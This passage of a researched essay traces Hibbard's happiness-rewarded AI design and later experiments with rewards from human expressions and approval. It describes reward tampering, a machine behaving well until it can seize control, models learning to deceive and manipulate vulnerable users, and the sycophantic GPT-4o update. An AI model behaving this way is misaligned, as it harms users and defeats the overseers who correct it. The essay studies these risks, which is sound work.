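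Relearning does not help, because after altering people, the machine checks its judgments with them, as the 2004 design requires, and they truthfully say that they are deeply satisfied with their lives. The recognizer therefore correctly scores them at 10 and earns its full reward for agreement. If the machine has altered only 60 people out of 100, the other 40 may object that this is not what they mean by satisfaction, but the altered majority outvotes them, and the machine gains by altering them next. A fixed classifier might even have hindered the machine slightly, because it would not have recognized contentment in people so changed that they no longer smiled.

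In 2006 Hibbard had challenged Yudkowsky to find a failure of friendliness in a machine that met six conditions. A machine that alters people can meet all of them:

- It recognizes people and their emotions accurately and keeps relearning how to do so.
- It kills nobody, so the low score for the dead never applies.
- It adds nobody, so it does not exploit the size of the population.
- It gives unhappiness extra weight, which merely leads it to alter the least happy people first.
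- It understands what makes each person happy, which helps it decide what to change.
- It understands how people affect one another, so it can remove the wishes that cause conflict.

Robin Lee Powell had come close to this objection that same month when he suggested that the machine could switch on people's "satisfaction centers". Hibbard did not mention him in the note.

A ban on altering people would be too broad. Treatment for depression makes patients easier to satisfy, and they may have begged for it. Learning to enjoy music also changes people, by letting them get more from the same life. Asking people beforehand whether they want a change isn't a sufficient test, because they may want some changes they would be wiser to refuse. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019), he agreed with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that people should resist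 the temptation to use AI to engineer human preferences. He called it an interesting question how people now would value futures in which their values had changed.

### Hutter, Dewey and Bostrom

Hibbard presented his error as one case of a general problem with reinforcement learning, and cited two researchers who had described it. One was Marcus Hutter, whose 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* defines AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, gives simpler worlds more weight and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

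The warning also appears in Hutter's earlier text *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, in a passage about robots that people reward. He wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents may increase their rewards by "psychologically manipulating their human 'teachers', or by ...". He regarded this as a sociological problem that any AI more intelligent than people would cause, not as a fault specific to AIXI.

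Hutter's teachers give the reward themselves, so a terrified teacher is as useful to the machine as a contented one. Threats would work less well for Hibbard's machine, because its recognizer would detect people's fear, but manipulation would still work. A manipulated teacher in Hutter's passage might regret the reward he gave if he understood what had happened. Hibbard's case goes further, because the altered people would have no regrets.

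The other researcher was Daniel Dewey, who argued in "Learning What to Value" (2011) that reinforcement learners will change their environments to maximize reward without achieving what their designers intended. People are part of a machine's environment, so the machine can change them too. Dewey instead proposed a machine that judges possible futures by its current estimate of what people value, rather than by the reward it would receive in them.

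*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that such a machine can still learn about values, using a method people have specified, whereas a reinforcement learner tries to predict what a black box will reward. But even a machine that correctly takes people's values as its goal might try to change those values to make them easier to satisfy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug.

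Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made similar cases widely known. Bostrom used the term "perverse instantiation" for when a machine fulfils its stated goal in a way its programmers never intended. In a summary of his examples published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces into smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it puts electrodes in their pleasure centers.

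Hibbard's own revisions follow a similar path, with each improvement in the definition leading the machine to intervene deeper in the person. A machine could satisfy a crude version of his 2001 classifier by freezing people's faces, and a version that detected pleasure itself by using electrodes. By 2008 he had moved to long-term life satisfaction, which a machine could achieve by changing what people want from life.

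*Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that failures on this scale require a great deal of success first, because someone has to build a machine more competent than any before it. Hibbard complained in 2006 that the smiley-face machine was too foolish to be so powerful. That complaint does not apply to a machine that alters people, since it understands them very well.

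### Altering people, fooling the recognizer and rewriting it

A machine can also raise its reward by interfering with the measurement. Suppose a lonely man's recognized satisfaction is 4. The table compares the machine's options.

| What the machine does | Is the man satisfied? | Is the recognizer's high score correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Helps him make friends | Yes | Yes |
| Removes his wish for company | Yes | Yes |
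| Shows the recognizer a convincing fake of him, laughing with friends | No | No |
| Rewrites the recognizer so that it always reports 10 | No | No |

A better recognizer would detect the fake. But it would not stop the machine from removing the man's wish for company, because the recognizer makes no mistake in that case. Accuracy alone also would not protect the recognizer from a machine that can rewrite it.

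In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had already considered an argument by the researchers Ring and Orseau that agents will alter their own observations to get a higher score, whatever is happening in the world. He answered by defining a machine's goal in terms of the state of the world in its internal model rather than its sensor readings.

Suppose that, as far as a machine can tell, a woman is equally likely to be lonely or ill. Company would raise her satisfaction to 8 if she is lonely but leave it at 4 if she is ill, and a doctor would do the reverse. If the machine covers its camera and guesses, it can expect a satisfaction of 6. If it looks first, it can expect 8, so it has a reason to keep its camera working. Hibbard acknowledged that this reason disappears in a completely predictable world once the machine has learned how that world works.

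The same machine would have no reason to avoid altering the woman, because the woman in its model really would be satisfied. Altering people is therefore a risk even with a machine whose goals concern the real world and which would never tamper with its own sensors.

Tampering is still a concern for machines that pursue the reward signal itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares such a machine to a trained grizzly bear that works out where the fish come from and no longer has any reason to perform. The machine could give itself the maximum reward indefinitely, but it would have an incentive to first gain enough control to make sure nobody could stop it.

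Until then it might behave well, like the machine that waits to make mannequins. If the reward is 7 for good behavior, 10 for successful tampering and 3 for a failed attempt, tampering raises the machine's expected reward only when its chance of success exceeds four in seven, or about 57%. The same arithmetic applies to a machine waiting to alter people.

### The smiley faces and the replacement

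Hibbard ended the 2012 note by returning to the smiley-face argument. He still thought it was wrong, for the reasons in his 2006 reply, but called it "moot" now that he had admitted the true error. His position is consistent, because a machine can alter people without mistaking a smiley for a human face. He now agreed with Yudkowsky that the design would fail, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky's broader question of how a machine will classify things its teachers never showed it did not become moot, because any later design that consults people also has to recognize them.

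*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* replaced the old proposal with a machine built in two stages. The first stage only observes and builds a model of the world, including everyone in it. The second acts to bring about futures that the modelled people, as they were before it began to act, would rate highly. The machine would therefore use the right-hand column of the table of futures, where altering people scores 2 and improving their lives scores 7. Hibbard also wanted it to update the people and values it consults as humanity changes, but he admitted that this could bring new risks. He offered no proof that the design would avoid all unintended behavior.

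## Machines rewarded for human expressions and approval, 2007 to 2026

By the time Hibbard withdrew his design in 2012, someone had already built a small part of it. The design works only if machines can read happy expressions and learn useful behavior from them, and if those expressions still go along with people's well-being when a machine is working hard to produce them. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, mostly with programs that could do little except find food in a maze, draw pictures or chat. No evidence links any of these programs to Hibbard's work. The later ones were usually rewarded for people's approval, such as a click on a thumbs-up button, rather than for people's happiness, as he proposed.

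### Two hours of smiling at a robot

In *Affect and Learning*, Broekens (2007) tested whether a simulated robot could learn from a person's face as a child learns from a parent's. The robot earned 10 points for finding food in a small maze and nothing for walking around. A person with nine blue stickers on their face watched it on a screen. A webcam tracked the stickers, and a program compared their positions with recordings of the same person looking neutral, happy and afraid. A smile added a small amount to the robot's latest reward, and a frightened look subtracted the same amount.

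The robot searched for the food 200 times in each run, but the person could reward it only during a few of those searches and only in one square of the maze. Broekens compared the average of 15 runs with a person watching to the average of 200 runs without one.

| Value of a smile or a frightened look | Searches with a person watching | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 or −0.5 | 20 to 30 | Faster learning, but the advantage faded afterwards |
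| +2 or −2 | 20 to 25 | Faster learning, but the advantage faded afterwards |
| +2 or −2, with a network learning to predict the person's reactions | 29 to 45 | Faster learning, and the advantage lasted |

The advantage lasted in the final version because the network went on supplying the predicted reactions as reward after the person had stopped.

The experiment shows that expressions can teach a machine, but it provides little evidence about whether they reveal happiness, because the smiles were deliberate instructions. After two hours of giving them, an observer had burning eyes and painful facial muscles. By then a smile meant that the robot had taken the right turn, whatever the observer was feeling. Broekens acknowledged that buttons would have worked just as well for the robot, but defended faces as a more natural way for people to communicate.

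Broekens also capped the robot's predictions, so no position could be valued above the largest single reward in the maze. Smiles worth 2 points each could therefore never add up to more than the food. An ordinary reinforcement learner has no such cap. With Broekens's discount factor of 0.99 per step, it would value an endless series of smiles at 2/(1 − 0.99), or 200 points, and would do better to stay in the square where it got them. A person would presumably stop smiling at a robot that stood still, but a network that had replaced the person might keep rewarding it.

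Reading people's reactions outside such a setup remained difficult. Broekens (2011) still listed three unsolved problems: recognizing that a person's behavior is feedback, using that feedback in a robot's learning, and doing this in real time.

### A program that learned to draw smiling cats

In 2018, seven researchers at MIT and Google made an argument close to Hibbard's without citing him. In *Learning via social awareness*, Jaques, McCleary and colleagues proposed that AI systems detect satisfaction in people's faces, body language and tone, and try to increase it. They expected a system with this motive to be safer because it "will be less likely to take actions against human interest". One of the seven, Rosalind Picard, had warned in 1997 that programs meant to detect emotions recognize only expressions.

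They tried the idea on Sketch RNN, a program that had learned to draw things like cats and crabs from a large collection of people's sketches:

1. In a pilot study, 7 people looked at 30 sketches and rated them. Sketches that made people look content or amused got higher ratings, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.55. Sketches that made them look sad or concentrated got lower ones.
2. On a website, 28 people looked at 334 sketches while a program measured their expressions through their webcams.
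3. A network learned to predict, from the 128 numbers that define each sketch, how people's faces would respond.
4. Another network learned to change those numbers so that the predicted response improved.

This is a small-scale version of Hibbard's plan to use predicted happiness as reward, and it worked with fewer than 70 sketches of each kind of object. In a test with 76 people, the new sketches produced significantly more amusement and less sadness than the old ones. Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended direction, but not by enough to rule out chance. In a second test, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches, preferring the new program's sketch 2,843 times and the old program's 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%.

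The second test matters more for Hibbard's proposal because it checked the result against something other than faces. After the program had learned to make drawings that people smiled at, people also said they liked its drawings better. Facial expressions therefore remained a fair guide to what people liked even after a program had optimized for them. But the program could change only a few pen strokes and could make people smile only by drawing, so the experiment could not test the claim about safety.

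The program, which was rewarded for human smiles, learned to draw cats with larger, smiling faces, among other things. Yudkowsky had imagined such a machine making smiley faces, but this one made them for real viewers, who liked them.

The expressions were hard to interpret even in this simple setting. People smiled at the idea of an AI drawing pictures and at their own faces on the screen, and one viewer beamed at a scribble. People also tended to look sadder as they saw more sketches, so the same sketch could get a worse reaction if it was shown later.

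Jaques and colleagues accounted for differences between people by measuring each viewer's expressions against that person's own average. This partly solves a problem that Hibbard had left open, because a reserved viewer no longer counts as less pleased than an exuberant one. It would work poorly for his machine, though, because someone who had looked miserable for years would have a low average, and the machine would score that person's usual misery as normal.

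### Reactions as clues

A machine can also use a smile to learn what someone wants, without trying to produce more smiles. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had 17 people watch a simulated taxi drive around a small map. The taxi gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers paid participants in proportion to the taxi's earnings but told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, so nobody was trying to teach the taxi.

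The payments solved a problem with the face collections of 2001, in which the faces labeled "happy" belonged to people who had agreed to look happy. Here the label for each reaction was the gain or loss that had just occurred, which had earned or cost the observer money. A network learned to estimate the gain or loss from movements of the face and head, without access to the map.

Six of the researchers first tried this themselves, watching the recordings with the three kinds of object disguised and ranking the objects from the observers' reactions. On a scale where 0 is the expected result of guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.21, and only one did clearly better than chance. The network also beat chance on new recordings of the people it had trained on.

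The researchers then ran a live test with ten new observers. Three kinds of object can be ranked in six ways, and the taxi kept a probability for each ranking. It updated these probabilities from the observer's reactions and drove according to the most likely ranking. It earned more than a randomly driven taxi in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, it ended up favoring a ranking that leads to the best possible driving. Beating a random driver is a low standard, and Cui and colleagues described the support as moderate.

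They also applied the network to 14 of the original observers as they watched a robot arm sort cans for recycling. The network's outputs, averaged over the observers, ranked eight recorded attempts in an order that correlated at 0.70 with the correct one. So the reactions it had been trained to interpret were not specific to the taxi task.

Reading and teaching therefore both worked to some extent. But the taxi treats a frown after a crash as evidence that crashes are bad, so it learns to avoid parked cars and gains nothing by making the observer laugh at something else. Hibbard's machine is rewarded for the recognized happiness itself, so a good joke after the crash would be as valuable to it as avoiding the crash. Treating reactions as evidence removes the incentive to joke instead, as long as the machine cannot change what the person wants.

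Cui and colleagues listed other differences between their experiment and ordinary life. Nothing the taxi did had large consequences later. The observers sat in an isolated room and watched only the taxi, whereas someone at home may frown at something unrelated to the machine, such as a phone bill. People who know that a machine adapts to their reactions may also fake them, as they could with Hibbard's machine. The researchers warned that companies might secretly record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages and use the recordings to make such material more persuasive.

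### Hearts and thumbs

These laboratory experiments needed cameras and volunteers, but companies with chat programs can collect reactions from millions of users without seeing their faces. In 2001, the year of Hibbard's column, a chat program called Cobot was already learning its users' preferences from signs of approval in their messages, as Broekens describes.

A few companies do work with expressions. In *Emotional intelligence for any application*, Hume AI advertises a voice system that measures expression, and invites customers to "Optimize for happiness". The company holds, as a principle of ethical AI, that algorithms should be guided by people's emotions to serve their preferences. In *Emotional intelligence is a training time property not a prompt*, it also offers to supply the reward signal for other developers' voice models. This is close to selling Hibbard's classifier as a product,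 but the company's marketing is not evidence that its systems have improved anyone's life.

Ratings are easier to collect than recordings of voices. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a network that predicts whether a user will respond to a message from Meta's AI assistant with a "love" reaction. It was trained on a million conversations, 100,000 of which contained such a reaction. The messages it scored highest were warm and often included a goodbye. One included the line "Keep shining your light!" The network was poor at telling factual answers from nonfactual ones, so its developers thought it was probably useful only for improving tone.

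The farewells arose because users often gave the reaction to messages that seemed to end a conversation on a good note. A goodbye was therefore a sign that the conversation had gone well. The network correctly learned this pattern, but its prediction was a poor reward because a model could increase it by saying goodbye without first having a good conversation.

### Bad advice for two users in a hundred

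In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a language model is trained to get good ratings from its users. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers then trained the model to make well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

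They chose four situations in which a good rating and good advice could come apart.

| Situation | What the simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wants to use drugs, steal or act violently | Support for the plan | Encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user cannot see the error | An answer that does not mention the error | Say the booking succeeded, or discourage the trip |
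| Someone wonders whether to try something harmful | Conversations in which they tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
| Someone asks a political question | Agreement with their views | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, learned it too.

Most people would probably rate such answers badly in therapy-like conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users easy to exploit, describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect did not depend on telling the model outright that a user was gullible.

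The majority who would reject harmful encouragement do not protect the minority who would welcome it if a model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose 100 people are tempted to start drinking again, and two would give encouragement a thumbs-up while 98 would give it a thumbs-down. A model that encourages everyone gets 2 good ratings and 98 bad ones. A model that can tell the groups apart gets 100 good ratings by encouraging the two and warning the 98. Hibbard expected his machines to know billions of people intimately, which would make the groups very easy to tell apart.

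The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the failed booking and began talking users out of their trips instead, which is harder to notice.

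In some tests the model also wrote out its reasoning before answering, and it almost always justified the harmful advice by claiming that it was good for the user. A model's written reasoning does not always show why it acts, but an inspector who checked only for concern about people's well-being would often have found it.

This experiment tests Hibbard's most important assumption, that human approval stays tied to well-being when a machine is trained to maximize it. The assumption failed in these conversations, but the simulated users were written to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough to cause the problem. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on real people's ratings learned to make wrong answers more convincing.

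Hibbard could also object to the short time horizon. The model's training conversations lasted one or two exchanges, so its reward did not depend on what later happened to the person who went back to drinking. The researchers tried up to ten steps, but training became unstable. A reward based on that person's happiness a year later would have favored discouraging the drinking. It would also have required following the person for a year and determining which of the machine's remarks had made the difference.

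### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI found out that users' ratings could help make a model sycophantic. On the 25th it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the problem. A post on its user forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

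OpenAI gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update had added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably made matters worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

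A hypothetical example shows how adding user ratings to the reward can favor flattery without anyone intending it. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the candid answer earns 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. Raising that share to 40% gives the flattering answer the higher reward, 7.2 to 6.8.

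OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged the tests partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the tests were unlikely to reveal that the ratings were misleading. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery at that stage and decided to trust the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

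Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still called the signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

This is better evidence about how real people rate a flattering machine than a simulation would be, but weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI made several changes at once, called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

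The episode is also weaker evidence against Hibbard's proposal because people can approve of an answer that makes them unhappy. Suppose a man who is furious with his brother asks ChatGPT whether to break off contact. It tells him he is right, and he clicks the thumbs-up button, angrier than before. A machine rewarded for his facial expression would have received a negative reward. Expressions would have been a better signal than approval in this case, but they would not have helped with the flattery, since people smile at compliments.

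The failure is more of a problem for Hibbard's hope that people could correct a machine by being unhappy with it. Users did correct ChatGPT within days, partly because the flattery was obvious, but the early testers had used the same model and liked it.

### Practice on a simulated friend

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Tencent came closer to Hibbard's original reward in *RLVER* by training a model on simulated feelings instead of ratings. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 play people with problems such as stress at school or a quarrel with a friend. Each simulated person had a personality, a history, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply from the model in training, DeepSeek-V3 inferred how the person would feel, updated an emotion score between 0 and 100, and wrote the person's next message.

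The model in training was a small one, Qwen2.5-7B. Its instructions were to improve a friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. A conversation lasted at most ten turns, and the reward for the whole conversation was

R = e_T / 100

where e_T is the emotion score at the end. If the friend finished at 85, the model earned 0.85. It could therefore afford to say something unwelcome early on, like Hibbard's machine recommending a dentist, but only if the friend felt better within ten turns.

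The table shows the results for the best version, which wrote out a plan before each reply.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support, average final score | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Emotional support, conversations ending below 10 | 76% | 9% |
| Everyday chat, average final score | 37.8 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.8 | 76.6 |

The small model nearly matched GPT-4o's score of 79.9 in emotional support. It remained well behind GPT-4o's 80.9 in everyday chat, so some of what it had learned seems specific to the kind of conversation it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the people in the tests as well as in training, so the same model judged the small model both times.

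During training, the model used more praise and expressions of deep empathy. It rarely gave advice or analyzed the person's problem. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and regard advice as a low-effort shortcut that their reward discouraged. That may be right for someone who mainly needs to talk, but the same change would appear if the simulator raised its emotion score more readily for praise than for advice. A student about to fail a course may feel better after ten turns of sympathy and still need a study plan.

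The researchers also tried simulated people who were harder to please and showed less of what they felt. Models trained with them did worse, even when tested with the same reserved people, where the best model's score fell from 59.6 to 44.7. Wang and colleagues suggest that reserved people give a learner too little feedback to discover what works. Hibbard's machine could have the same difficulty with people who show a computer little of what they feel, as the users of the fake appointment system did.

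Of these systems, this one most resembles the machine Hibbard described in 2002, which was to practice on simulated people and learn from their simulated happiness. It shows that a model can learn a great deal from such a reward. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that the simulator's scores agree closely with psychological questionnaires about relationships. They call the rewards "verifiable" because the simulator derives each score by explicit steps, but nobody can check the scores against a real person's feelings because the person is simulated.

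### What people want to hear

Researchers have also begun to ask whether real people are better off after talking to models that please them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that approval and long-term well-being often diverge when people ask about their relationships, habits or difficult decisions. They cite three findings:

- Language models endorse questionable views of a situation far more often than people do.
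- People readily take personal advice from AI assistants, but their well-being does not improve as a result.
- Models that flatter people make them more dependent on the model and less inclined to help or make up with others.

The finding about advice is the most relevant to Hibbard, because the study measured well-being directly. It shows that people can willingly accept a machine's help without becoming happier, though it doesn't show that the advice did harm. Anderson and colleagues also describe press reports of users who lost sleep and lost touch with reality over days or weeks of conversation, while the assistant kept encouraging them. In one case the user asked for a sanity check, and the assistant carried on as before. Such reports cannot show how often this happens or whether training on approval caused it.

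Anderson and colleagues trace the divergence between ratings and well-being to the credit assignment problem, because a rating arrives at once and a change in well-being may take weeks. Developers of current chatbots therefore train them mostly on ratings, not on the simulated futures that Hibbard had in mind. Companies that earn money from frequent use have little reason to wait for slower measures.

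Anderson and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles Hibbard's later versions. They want AI companies to offer a mode trained for long-term well-being, with rewards for results such as less regret and steady progress toward a person's goals. Researchers would measure these results with established questionnaires over weeks or longer, rather than from people's faces. The proposal also covers effects on others, so that the assistant would not please one person at another's expense.

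It leaves users more control than Hibbard's design does. They would have to choose this mode, and could decide whether they wanted an assistant that carries out requests, thinks along with them or challenges them. If the assistant disagreed with them, it would have to explain why and they could overrule it, a rule Hibbard's design lacked.

Some of these proposed rewards have the weakness that Hibbard admitted in 2012. For example, an assistant could improve a woman's answers on a questionnaire about regret by persuading her to expect less from life, and she might then see no reason to overrule it.
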